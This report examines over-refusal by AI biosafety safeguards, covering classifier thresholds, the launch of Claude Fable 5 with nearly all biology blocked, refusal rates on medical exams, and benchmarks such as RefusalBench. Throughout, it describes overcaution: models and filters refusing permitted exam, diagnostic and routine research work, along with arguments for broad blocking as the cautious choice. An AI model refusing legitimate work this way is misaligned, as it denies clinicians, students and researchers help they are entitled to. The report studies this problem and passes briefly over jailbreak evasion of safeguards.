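# Over-refusal of legitimate biology and medical questions by AI biosafety safeguards

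## Why biosafety safeguards block harmless questions

Developers of AI chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude add safeguards meant to stop people from getting help with biological weapons. These safeguards also block many questions unrelated to weapons. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) gave lists of patients' symptoms to Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most capable publicly available model, and asked for the ten likeliest diagnoses. Three of the patients had Marfan syndrome, an inherited disorder of connective tissue. Two of those requests were answered and the third was refused.

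Over-refusal is a false positive, in which a safeguard blocks or declines a harmless or legitimate request. The opposite error, under-refusal, is a false negative, in which the system answers a request it should have refused. Both errors are likely in biology because so much of the field is dual-use, meaning the same knowledge serves beneficial and harmful ends. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the examples of live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the pathogen they want to prevent, and the blood-pressure drug captopril, which came out of work on toxic components of snake venom.

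### Where safeguards can stop a request

The *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, groups defences by what they do: limiting what a model knows (for example, by removing pathogen-engineering protocols from its training data), shaping how it responds, monitoring its use and intervening, controlling who gets access, and supporting defences outside the AI system. A user who asks a question mostly encounters the response training and the monitoring.

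Developers do refusal training before they release a model. They show it dangerous requests paired with polite refusals, or reward it for responses that human raters prefer, until it declines such requests in its own words, which is called a model refusal. It is fairly easy to get around with a jailbreak, a prompt written to bypass a model's restrictions. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tested a large set of jailbreaks on a model that had only refusal training, and the model blocked 14% of them.

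Developers surround the main model with safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers. An input classifier checks the request before the main model answers. An output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it and cuts it off once a running harmfulness score passes a limit. Either classifier can trigger a block regardless of what the main model would have said. The results of Okonkwo and colleagues show signs of both kinds of block. Of 305 specialist exam questions that Fable 5 refused, 266 returned no text, which fits a block before the model began to write. The system blocked the other 39 responses even though they contained substantial clinical reasoning.

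When a safeguard blocks a request, some developers pass it to a less capable model that can answer with less risk, instead of returning an error message. Anthropic initially left this switch to users. Its help page *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters* suggested that blocked users switch to the older Sonnet 4 for the rest of the conversation. Anthropic made the switch automatic for Fable 5.

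The last layer applies to the account. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) describes monitors that block a suspicious response and start an automated review, with human reviewers joining when needed. OpenAI can suspend the account and, in egregious cases, notify the police. Anthropic runs slower, more powerful classifiers over past conversations. These run too late to stop an answer, but they detect jailbreaks that got through and help the company measure how often its real-time filters block legitimate users.

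### How a classifier draws the line

Anthropic's method, which Sharma and colleagues describe, begins with a list of rules that the company calls a constitution. The rules name forbidden content, such as purifying restricted chemicals or scaling up their production, and allowed content, such as explaining high-school chemistry or listing common medications. A language model without safety training then writes large numbers of requests and answers for each rule. The researchers create more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks, and they add a pool of ordinary harmless conversations. They then train a language model to tell forbidden content from allowed content.

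Adding examples drawn from the list of allowed content improved the classifiers' detection of attacks by more than 40%, probably because a classifier that recognises harmless chemistry can apply a stricter standard to everything else. For the biology classifiers Anthropic deployed in May 2025, the constitution had three parts: prohibited uses, clearly permissible uses, and uses that "could be permissible" but bear on the company's threat models. Much pathogen research seems to belong in the third group.

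The classifier outputs a score, and the developer has to decide how high a score triggers a block. In setting that threshold, the developer accepts some over-refusal in advance. Sharma and colleagues tried many thresholds and kept the combination that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives. On WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, the limit was 5% for single-message exchanges and an increase of half a percentage point for longer ones.

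Classifiers often learn to flag vocabulary, such as pathogen names and laboratory terms, that is common in both dangerous and harmless biology. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces this effect inside several language models. When the researchers removed only the openly harmful words from a harmful training example, the remaining phrasing still triggered refusals. The harmless questions that a model rejected were also closer to such phrasing in its internal representations than the ones it accepted. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) reports that as small models learned to refuse toxic prompts, they also came to refuse more than 20% of prompts that merely looked toxic. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) finds that stock opening phrases in the training answers can make a model more sensitive to surface cues, even when those phrases contain no refusal. These experiments concern refusals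 that the model itself writes, but the mechanism plausibly carries over to safety classifiers, which are usually language models trained on similar labelled examples.

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) includes a task from antivenom research that asks an AI system to design small proteins that bind to cobra toxin. The goal is to neutralise a poison, but a filter that reacts to the word "toxin" cannot distinguish this from a harmful request. The paper lists "pathogen" and "immune evasion" as other likely triggers. Encoded text can also trigger filters. Anthropic trains its input classifiers to block attempts to set up a secret code with the model, and its help page warns that hexadecimal strings and the identifiers programmers use for versions of their code can set off the filter.

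Classifiers wrongly block fewer harmless questions when they are trained on specialist text, and more when the questions are difficult. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), a filter built on a model already trained on biomedical text wrongly blocked 1.0% of 300 harmless prompts about proteins, while Llama Guard, a general-purpose filter, blocked 11.3%. Sharma and colleagues' classifiers wrongly blocked 1.5% of chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad exam for AI models, and 26% of those from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. People asking expert questions are therefore the most exposed to over-refusal. Larger classifiers made fewer such mistakes, which suggests that the small ones could not interpret the harder chemistry.

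### Why rare threats produce many false alarms

Even an accurate filter blocks far more harmless requests than harmful ones when harmful ones are rare. As an invented example, suppose a model receives 1,000,000 biology requests, 20 of them harmful. One filter catches 95% of harmful requests and has a false-positive rate (the share of harmless requests that it blocks) of 0.5%. A stricter filter catches 99% and has a false-positive rate of 10%.

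| Filter (invented figures) | Harmful requests stopped, of 20 | Harmless requests blocked | Harmless blocks per catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 95%, false-positive rate 0.5% | 19 | about 5,000 | about 263 |
| Catches 99%, false-positive rate 10% | 19.8 on average | about 100,000 | about 5,050 |

The second filter stops, on average, 0.8 more harmful requests than the first and blocks 95,000 more harmless ones. That is about 119,000 harmless requests blocked for each additional harmful request stopped, far more than the average of 5,050.

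Whether such an exchange is worth making depends on what each error costs. Let *p* be the probability that a request serves a harmful purpose, *L* the expected harm that blocking it would avert if it does, and *c* the cost of refusing a legitimate user. Answering carries an expected loss of *pL*. Blocking carries an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*c*. Blocking is the better choice when *pL* is larger than (1 − *p*)*c*, which rearranges to:

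*p* > *c* / (*c* + *L*)

If averting one misuse is worth a thousand wrongful refusals, blocking a request is justified when its chance of being harmful is above about 0.1%. Of the 5,019 requests that the first filter flags, 19 are harmful, or about 0.4%, so blocking them is justified on average. If averting one misuse is worth only a hundred wrongful refusals, the threshold rises to about 1%, and blocking them is no longer justified on average. Tightening from the first filter to the second makes sense only when averting one misuse is worth at least about 119,000 wrongful refusals. A developer with no usable filter must either answer all biology questions or refuse them all, and in this example it should refuse them once averting one misuse is worth more than about 50,000 wrongful refusals.

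*L* shrinks when the answer is easy to find elsewhere, because blocking it then prevents very little harm. *L* is also smaller for isolated facts. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic wrote that its new safeguards were not meant to withhold commonly available single facts, such as the chemical formula of the nerve agent sarin. It expected an attacker to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a single answer would help little.

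One reason to think *L* is large is that a virus can spread far beyond its first target. There is also some evidence of uplift, the added ability to cause harm that a person gains from an AI model beyond other sources. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports trials in which participants had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Biodefence experts gave much higher scores to plans written with Claude models without safeguards than to plans written with only the internet. These trials did not test laboratory work, and an earlier laboratory pilot with eight people found no uplift. Nobody can yet give a defensible estimate of *L*. Anthropic wrote in May 2025 that no solid real-world statistics existed from which to quantify the risk.

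*c* shrinks when the blocked user still gets a good answer. A fallback model can provide one, but Okonkwo and colleagues found no sign of a fallback when they sent their questions through Anthropic's programming interface. OpenAI's practice of giving a general explanation without laboratory detail can also reduce *c*. When AI systems carry out long tasks on their own, *c* grows because a refusal at any step can make the whole task fail, as Wintermute and colleagues note.

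Attackers have a reason to lower a filter's estimate of the probability that a request is harmful. Someone who wants to make a weapon will try to sound like a vaccine researcher, so an innocent-looking request is weaker evidence of innocence than it would be if nobody were trying to deceive the filter. This is the main argument for a safety margin, a band of requests that the developer blocks as a precaution even though they are very probably harmless.

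### How developers described the cost in 2025

In work from January 2025, Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic first tested classifiers with thresholds set for maximum robustness. These refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service, which the researchers called impractical. An improved version refused about 1.74%. Another set, which looked only for chemical-weapons content, blocked more than 95% of jailbreak attempts and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

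That last figure is small partly because most people who use a chatbot are not asking about chemistry. In a separate sample of chemistry conversations, the same classifiers blocked an additional 3.4%, about nine times as much. An average over all traffic can make a safeguard look almost harmless even when most of the legitimate questions it blocks come from one profession.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the first working version of these classifiers, part of a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous enough to need them, though it had not established that it was. It said it aimed to block "a narrow class of harmful information", at first only about biological weapons. It called false positives inevitable and expected them to affect a narrow range of traffic.

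Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) says that in tests before release, its classifiers blocked 72.3% of the items in the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of laboratory troubleshooting questions whose makers had left out some clearly hazardous material. Anthropic counted this as evidence of good coverage, but to a virologist with an ordinary question about a failed experiment it would look like over-refusal. The report also describes a quick retraining of one classifier to resist newly found jailbreaks. Attacks then succeeded far less often, but wrongful blocks on GPQA's biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thought more examples of harmless advanced biology would probably correct this.

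In a June 2025 post on biology, OpenAI said that its default for the general public would "intentionally err on the side of caution". For dual-use subjects such as virology and genetic engineering, the models would offer high-level explanations and withhold step-by-step instructions and help with laboratory problems. OpenAI promised fuller access for vetted institutions but did not estimate in the post how many legitimate requests the policy would affect. A month later, the Frontier Model Forum listed a high rate of false positives, including legitimate scientific queries, as a known limitation of automated monitoring.

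*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an improved successor that judges each answer together with the question that prompted it. A detector that needs very little compute screens all traffic using the main model's internal activity, and passes about 5.5% of it to a stronger classifier for the final decision. In a trial on live traffic in December 2025, the system flagged 0.05% of requests, compared with 0.38% a year earlier. Much of that drop probably came from recalibration, since the older design, rebuilt for comparison, refused only 0.073%. The detector on its own also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the conventional classifiers did, a weakness that an average over all traffic would hide.

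By 2026 Anthropic had concluded that its newest model could significantly help a malicious actor, a possibility it had only been unable to rule out a year earlier. In June it released Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the company told reporters at the time that it was starting out conservatively. In August it rewrote the classifier's constitution to allow many more harmless uses, which in its own tests cut biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85%. Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and coursework now mostly get through, while those about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model.

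## Claude Fable 5: a model released with almost all biology blocked

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 together with Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 went to a small group of cybersecurity and infrastructure organisations, while Fable 5 was open to the public. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said that for the time being Fable 5 would pass "most requests related to biology and chemistry" to Claude Opus 4.8, its next most capable model, which would answer instead, and the user would see a notice. Anthropic admitted that the safeguards were stricter than ideal, and said they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

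### Why Anthropic chose a broad filter

Earlier Claude models blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. Anthropic was no longer certain that this was enough, because it had reason to worry about well-resourced groups seeking help with highly risky research, and its models had become better at real scientific tasks. Both concerns favour a broad filter. A well-equipped laboratory has little use for a beginner's recipe and would probably ask the same questions as any other research laboratory, so a filter that blocks only questions about weapons would miss it.

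As evidence, Anthropic described a test on adeno-associated viruses, which gene therapies use to carry genes into cells. Models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell, using unpublished candidates from Dyno Therapeutics. Mythos-class models outperformed specialised protein models without training for the task. Anthropic argued that the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. But it also said that shell assembly is the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting. The result is therefore better evidence of general skill in biology than of an ability to help build a weapon.

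In August Anthropic made the stronger claim that its assessments showed Fable 5 "could provide significant uplift" to a malicious actor. It also cited the US intelligence community's view that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes, which a frontier model could accelerate.

Anthropic also said that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months, and the narrower filter did arrive about two months after the launch. Biologists would not have had Fable 5's help with biology in June under either plan. With the broad filter, Opus 4.8 answered their questions, and they could have used it during a delay too. Compared with a delay, then, the broad filter did little harm to biologists beyond irritating them and interrupting their work, and users in other fields got the new model sooner. Critics were comparing it with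 a filter that could tell coursework from weapons research, which Anthropic had not yet built.

### Complaints from users and scientists

In an unsigned test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, the tester put 120 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU exam to Fable 5 through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The early filter blocked all 15 questions in high-school biology, including one about natural selection in giraffes. It also blocked 11 of 15 in virology, 9 of 15 in college chemistry and 8 of 15 in college medicine, but none in mathematics, philosophy, econometrics or computer security. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions.

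With only fifteen questions per subject, the four-question gap between high-school biology and virology may be chance. But the filter was clearly failing to separate school biology from research biology. The tester got an error message for each block, with no answer from Opus 4.8, and warned that one such error could halt a longer automated job. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, also reported that harmless requests had set off the safeguards and that some users' sessions had stopped mid-task.

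Researchers objected within days, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. Behnam Neyshabur, a former principal scientist at Anthropic, wrote on social media, "Working on AI for cancer? Sorry, I can't help you." Some of the anger was about a plan, which Anthropic dropped, to downgrade certain answers without telling the user. Anthropic said about 95% of cases involved no rerouting and promised to reduce wrongful blocks as quickly as it could.

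The filter also hindered outside testing. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes several independent organisations that could not fully evaluate the model because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. This makes it harder for outsiders to check the capabilities that Anthropic cites to justify the filter.

In mid-June the model went offline after the US government issued an export-control directive suspending access for foreign nationals. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that the Commerce Department later lifted the controls and that access began to return on 1 July. Kanchwala reported in *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 After US Lifts Export Curbs* that Anthropic had meanwhile added a classifier to block exploit attempts. The new classifier suggests that the government was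 concerned about cybersecurity rather than biology.

Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, a guest essay by an anonymous biologist, appeared while the model was offline. The biologist argued that all technology is dual-use, so anyone who wants to restrict a new one has to show that its balance of harm and benefit is unusually bad. The biologist also argued that dangerous abilities would emerge gradually, leaving time to respond, because progress in biology depends on slow experiments that a smarter model cannot avoid by reasoning.

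That argument also weakens the complaint about lost research. If slow experiments hold back weapon makers, they hold back drug developers too, so a drug developer loses less when a filter blocks the model. Yet the biologist also believed that frontier models could save millions of lives.

The essay is more persuasive when it criticizes the lack of public evidence. Outsiders cannot see the tasks, inputs or answers in Anthropic's biological risk tests, so they cannot judge how well the tests measure risk. The biologist instead looked through BioMysteryBench, a set of bioinformatics problems that Anthropic had released, and reported several errors. One problem was to identify which human organ a dataset came from, but the genes were from a mouse. The biologist had not checked every problem and allowed that the private tests might be "perfectly fine". Mistakes in a bioinformatics benchmark are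 only weak evidence about tests of weapons risk, and publishing the risk tests in full could help an attacker. Still, the case for a broad filter depends on how much harm it prevents, and Anthropic asked the public to accept its estimate largely on trust.

### How refusals changed Fable 5's medical exam scores

Okonkwo and colleagues measured the filter's effect on a much larger scale in July. They tested Fable 5, its predecessors Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5 on eight sets of biomedical questions, four text-only and four with images. They scored the answers against fixed keys rather than with an AI grader, and counted refusals separately from wrong answers.

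MedQA consists of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. In PubMedQA, the model answers yes, no or maybe based on the abstract of a research paper, which the researchers included in the prompt. MedXpertQA Text questions come from specialist board exams, and in RareBench the model has to diagnose a rare disease.

| Question set | Fable 5 refused | Fable 5's accuracy, refusals counted as wrong | Fable 5's accuracy on answered questions | Accuracy of the other three models |
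|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 222 of 1,273 (17.4%) | 79.7% | 96.6% | 94.3–96.0% |
| PubMedQA | 200 of 1,000 (20.0%) | 65.0% | 81.3% | 71.7–76.6% |
| MedXpertQA Text | 305 of 2,450 (12.4%) | 57.7% | 66.1% | 50.5–54.6% |
| RareBench (first diagnosis correct) | 1,115 of 1,122 (99.4%) | 0.4% | too few answers | 20.9–27.7% |

The other three models refused between 0.0% and 0.4% of the questions in these sets. Of the 1,273 MedQA questions, Fable 5 refused 222, answered about 1,015 correctly and got about 36 wrong. It therefore scored 96.6% on the questions it answered, but 79.7% if refusals are counted as wrong. Anyone who saw only the lower score would conclude that Anthropic's newest model knew less medicine than Opus 4.6.

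The refused questions were not especially hard. All three other models answered 215 of those 258 questions correctly, so they were all right on at least 179 of the 222 that Fable 5 refused. The 96.6% is still not strictly comparable with the other models' scores, because it leaves out the refused questions and theirs include them. The safest reading is that the four models perform about equally on MedQA.

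Most of the refusals were in basic science. Questions from Step 1 of the licensing exam, which covers what students learn before clinical training, made up 92.3% of the MedQA refusals but 45.1% of the questions Fable 5 answered. This implies that Fable 5 refused about 30% of the Step 1 questions and about 3% of the more clinical ones. The image version of MedXpertQA showed a similar pattern, and many of its refused questions described a patient but tested knowledge of antibody structure, drug receptors or the heart's electrical activity. A filter built to catch research biology would plausibly flag such material more often than a question about which scan to order.

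RareBench did not fit this pattern. Diagnosing a patient from a list of symptoms is clinical work, yet Fable 5 refused nearly all of it. The original prompt told the model that it was a decision support system assisting a specialist. When the researchers resent the 1,115 refused cases with a plain request for the ten most likely diagnoses, Fable 5 still refused 1,011 of them (about 91%). The results on PathVQA, a set of questions about microscope images of tissue, were also hard to explain. Fable 5 refused 41.5% of the questions, and the researchers found nothing that the refused ones had in common.

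The paper's explanation of the RareBench refusals contains an error. The researchers compared the four collections from which the cases came:

| Collection | Cases | Refusal rate | Implied refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAMEDIS | 624 | 99.7% | 622 |
| LIRICAL | 369 | 85.4% | 315 |
| MME | 40 | 85.0% | 34 |
| HMS | 82 | 48.8% | 40 |
| Total | 1,115 | | 1,011 |

The researchers presented these rates as results of the original prompt, but the rates almost certainly come from the rerun with the plain prompt. A rate of 48.8% would mean that Fable 5 answered 42 of the HMS cases, yet under the original prompt it refused all but seven cases in the whole benchmark. The rates also match the totals from the rerun. The refused RAMEDIS cases that the researchers reviewed were mostly severe metabolic disorders in children, while the answered HMS cases were mostly autoimmune diseases in adults, so the type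 of disease seems to have mattered under the plain prompt.

The researchers also ruled out the possibility that symptom lists mentioning early death triggered the refusals, because the refusal rate was 100% with such terms and 98.6% without them. But that comparison used the original prompt, with which the model refused almost every case. All seven cases it didn't refuse lacked those terms, which would happen by chance only about once in 300 times. The possibility is worth testing again on the results from the plain prompt.

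### Why the researchers saw no fallback

All 1,945 refusals came back under Fable 5's name, although Okonkwo and colleagues had expected Opus 4.8 to take over the blocked questions. This probably happened because no fallback was set up. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for developers who use the model through its programming interface, a blocked request returns a refusal unless the developer has arranged a fallback. The developer can name a substitute model in the request and switch on a test feature, or set up the retry in their own software. Okonkwo and colleagues mention neither in their description of the method.

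Most of Anthropic's own apps would have answered a blocked question with Opus 4.8, but a medical app built without the fallback setting would have returned no answer. On exam questions, the fallback would recover most of the loss. If Opus 4.8 had answered the 222 refused MedQA questions as accurately as it answered the whole set, the combined score would have been about 96%. But in blind comparisons, Anthropic's scientists preferred molecular biology hypotheses from Mythos 5 to those from Opus-class models about 80% of the time, so a researcher who falls back to Opus gets noticeably weaker help.

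The researchers also contrasted their refusal rates with Anthropic's figure of under 5% of sessions. Both figures can be correct, because Anthropic averaged over all kinds of sessions and the study used only biomedical questions. The researchers also wondered whether the documented classifier was responsible for the refusals, since ordinary exam questions don't resemble the design of viral shells. But Anthropic had said at launch that the filter would catch most biology, and in August it confirmed that it had deliberately blocked almost all biology.

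### The August update

On 7 August, Anthropic announced the narrower filter, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. The company had rewritten the classifier's rules, asked internal and external experts for comments, produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. Blocked requests now went to a newer model, Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development, because the filter still blocked dual-use subjects such as virology.

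Anthropic illustrated the change with a diagram that arranges requests from clearly harmless on the left to clearly harmful on the right, with dual-use requests next to the harmful ones. The filter blocks everything to the right of a boundary, and the safety margin is the space between that boundary and the dual-use requests. At launch the boundary was far to the left, and the update moved it to the right.

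The diagram shows only the effect of raising the classifier's threshold, which moves the boundary along a fixed line of requests. That alone tends to let through more harmful requests along with the harmless ones. Anthropic says its classifier also became better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones. If so, many requests changed places on the line, and wrongful blocks could fall without more harmful requests getting through.

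The 85% figure measures the drop in the number of blocks, not the share of harmless requests that the filter still blocks (the false-positive rate), so it doesn't show how much of each took place. If the launch filter blocked 900 of every 1,000 harmless biology requests, an 85% cut would leave 135, a false-positive rate of 13.5%. If it blocked 200, the cut would leave 30, or 3%. The rate also depends on who decides what is harmless. Anthropic treats a block on dual-use research as correct, while a vaccine developer with a legitimate project would call it a false positive.

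The number of fallbacks is also almost useless for measuring missed threats, because harmful requests are so rare that the total would be about the same if the new classifier missed half of the ones the old classifier caught. When it released the update, Anthropic did not publish how often the old and new classifiers missed harmful requests, but it said it had verified that the new one "would still generally trigger" for harmful content and dual-use research. The update clearly helped people with everyday health and coursework questions, but outsiders cannot tell whether it reduced safety.

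### Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2

When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, it described the improvement more narrowly. In August, the 85% had referred to all biology-related fallbacks, but in *Made with Fable 5.1* it refers to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The two figures would be equal only if nearly all the earlier fallbacks had been elementary questions, or if other blocks had fallen by a similar share. Requests involving life sciences research and development still went to the Opus models. Anthropic found the new model more capable in biology than its predecessor but still short of its next risk tier, so it kept the same restrictions on research biology.

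Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users already wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, warned in its documentation page *Claude Fable 5.1* that refusal rates were "materially higher than on previous Claude models", and advised customers to expect refusals when designing their software. The warning covers cybersecurity and the life sciences together, so it does not show how many of those refusals involved biology.

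Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November. Anthropic said in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards allowed it to offer the model to everyone, and it directed biomedical researchers to a verification programme. According to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, many biology queries still go to a less capable model. In most Claude apps, Opus 5 answers them automatically, but developers using the API still have to set up the fallback themselves.

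## Three benchmarks that count wrongful refusals

The medical exams in the Okonkwo study contained almost nothing that a safeguard ought to block, so they could not show whether a model that refused less was better at telling requests apart or had weaker safeguards. Three benchmarks from 2026 mix harmless requests with risky ones and count both refusals of harmless requests and answers to risky ones as errors. None of the three papers tested Fable 5, but they cover Anthropic's earlier models and many competing ones.

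### RefusalBench: one task, three targets

RefusalBench appeared in May. Its authors, who work at the company Applied Scientific Intelligence, had noticed that one developer's model would answer a routine prompt that another's refused. They wanted to help researchers choose a model to run automated protein-design software.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 141 prompts in 47 groups of three. The prompts in each group ask for the same task, such as designing a protein that binds to a target, but name different targets. The benign target is an ordinary human protein. The borderline target comes from a pathogen that requires a high-containment laboratory or that the World Health Organization treats as a priority. The dual-use target either comes from one of the most tightly controlled organisms, including those on the US list of "select agents" (regulated pathogens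 and toxins), or is labeled as a toxin in a standard protein database.

The researchers sent each prompt five times to 19 models, and a panel of AI models sorted the answers. Outright refusals and deflections to a different task counted as refusals, while partial answers with caveats did not. To measure how well a model separated the tiers, the researchers used Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing:

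*J* = share of dual-use prompts refused − share of benign prompts refused

J is the share of dual-use prompts a model refuses minus the share of benign prompts it refuses. It is 1 for a model that refuses every dual-use prompt and no benign ones, and 0 for a model that refuses both equally often, however strict it is. xAI's Grok 4.20 had the highest J, 0.787, refusing 81.7% of dual-use prompts and 3.0% of benign ones. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 refused the most prompts overall but had a J close to zero.

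| Model | Benign prompts refused | Dual-use prompts refused | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.787 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.3% | 100.0% | 0.677 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100.0% | 0.667 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 0.298 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100.0% | 0.234 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.132 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.038 |

Claude Opus 4.5 refused 32.9% of benign prompts, and the other eleven models each refused 6.0% or less. Overall refusal rates in the paper's abstract range from 0.1% to 94.6%, counting outright refusals and deflections. A passage in the results gives a range of 0.6% to 94.9%, apparently because it also counts answers that were empty, cut off or off topic.

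Between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, J fell by 65%. The newer model refused 23 prompts that its predecessor had answered, 21 of them benign, and answered none that its predecessor had refused. Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use prompt, so a stricter filter could only add errors on this benchmark. A stricter filter might still have stopped more disguised attacks, but the researchers did not test those. Applied Scientific Intelligence's public results table, *RefusalBench*, shows a partial recovery with Opus 4.8, which refused 57% of benign prompts, although two of the three AI judges had changed by then. As of November, the table included no model released since September.

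After adjusting for task and tier, the odds of a refusal were about 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for the others. The plausible range is wide, about 6 to 78, because the comparison includes only 18 models. The researchers found no effect of the developer's home country, but had too few models to detect a moderate one. They attribute the Anthropic effect to the whole service, including its filters, and note that 99.8% of Anthropic's refusals carried the reason code "safety policy". The scoring rules automatically give this code to answers that a content filter blocked, so the figure is less informative than it looks.

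The researchers also tried different background instructions on a subset of prompts. When the instruction said the user was a credentialed biomedical researcher, Sonnet 4.6 refused 61.7% of the benign prompts, up from 41.7%. The subset had only 12 benign prompts, but the unsupported claim of credentials did not reduce refusals in this test.

One weakness of J as a measure of safety is that it gives both error rates the same weight, however rare harmful requests are. The two invented filters described earlier, which caught 95% and 99% of harmful requests, would have J values of 0.945 and 0.89. The first would score higher even if averting one misuse were worth a million wrongful refusals, which would make the second the better choice.

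The prompts also make the tiers easy to recognise. The paper's sample dual-use prompt describes its target as a toxin and a select agent, so a filter that only matched those words could get a high J.

### BioSecBench-Refusal: research tasks with hidden hazards

BioSecBench-Refusal, released in July, is harder to pass by spotting words. Wintermute and colleagues, who created it, work mainly at American Wetware and LatchBio. According to LatchBio's *Latch Biosecurity*, the company offers AI developers benchmarks, audits and identity checks on applicants, so it gains if developers decide that their safeguards need work. The group also had a complaint as users. In LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, Patrick Boyle of American Wetware says of using frontier AI for bioengineering that "my daily experience is one of frustration".

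Fourteen experts wrote 61 routine tasks, each tied to a published study, and 46 fictional tasks that resemble ordinary research but contain a hidden hazard. A model can recognise the hazard only by analysing the attached data. The models worked as agents, opening files and running software over many steps. The researchers tested ten models, six of them in two harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools), for a total of 16 configurations.

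These configurations refused between 7% and 74% of routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of hazardous ones. Nearly all refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones, which would give them a J below zero. Most refusals were provider-side blocks. OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks given to GPT-5.5, and the model itself refused another 4%.

### Do refusals follow wording or biology?

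Wintermute and colleagues infer that the wording of a request triggers most refusals and the underlying biology matters much less. Their main evidence is a correlation of 0.91, across configurations, between refusal rates on routine tasks and on hazardous ones. Both sets of tasks contain technical vocabulary that a filter might flag.

The correlation is weak evidence for this, because it would also appear if every filter assessed the biology perfectly but developers had set different thresholds. A stricter threshold raises refusals on both sets. The configurations are also not independent, because half of them use Anthropic's models.

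The gap between the two sets is better evidence. A filter that responded to the biology should refuse hazardous tasks more often than routine ones, and nearly all the configurations did the opposite. But the experts had deliberately filled the routine tasks with likely trigger words and kept obvious warning signs out of the hazardous ones. The result shows that wording can outweigh biology when the two conflict, but not how many everyday refusals wording explains. A more direct test would be to reword the same task and check whether the refusals stop.

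RefusalBench gives some support to a different explanation, that the filter responds to how directly someone could use the output. All its benign prompts concern human proteins, yet Anthropic's models refused 10.1% of those about predicting a protein's structure, 33.9% of those about designing a binder and 83.6% of those about designing an enzyme. Weidener and colleagues suggest this explanation, though they accept that keywords could also explain the pattern. They had ranked the eight task types in advance by how directly the output could be used, and report a correlation of 0.976 between their ranking and the refusal rates. The correlation calculated from their published rates is about 0.88, which is still strong.

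In September LatchBio ran Fable 5.1 through its biology benchmarks. On the biosecurity tasks, most refusals came almost instantly, which suggests that the input classifier reacted to the request. On the other benchmarks, most came after the model had started its analysis, typically four commands in, so something other than the opening request must have triggered them. On the TxBench-PP benchmark, the model answered only 7 of 100 tasks. It also refused some work on how human genetic variants affect drug response, but never refused a task about model organisms such as zebrafish or mice.

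Refusal rates also depended on the harness. On the SpatialBench-Verified benchmark, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time in one harness and 16.8% in another. The biology was the same in both, so the difference must come from how each harness presents the work to the model and its filters. This is probably the clearest sign that features unrelated to risk affect refusals.

Wintermute and colleagues hope models that reason about the biology will judge requests better than filters do. To test this, they told the models that a task might raise a biosecurity concern and asked them whether to accept it. GPT-5.5 and Grok then correctly refused 14.5% to 19.6% of hazardous tasks, up from 13%. But GPT-5.5's own refusals of routine tasks rose more, from 4% to 20%.

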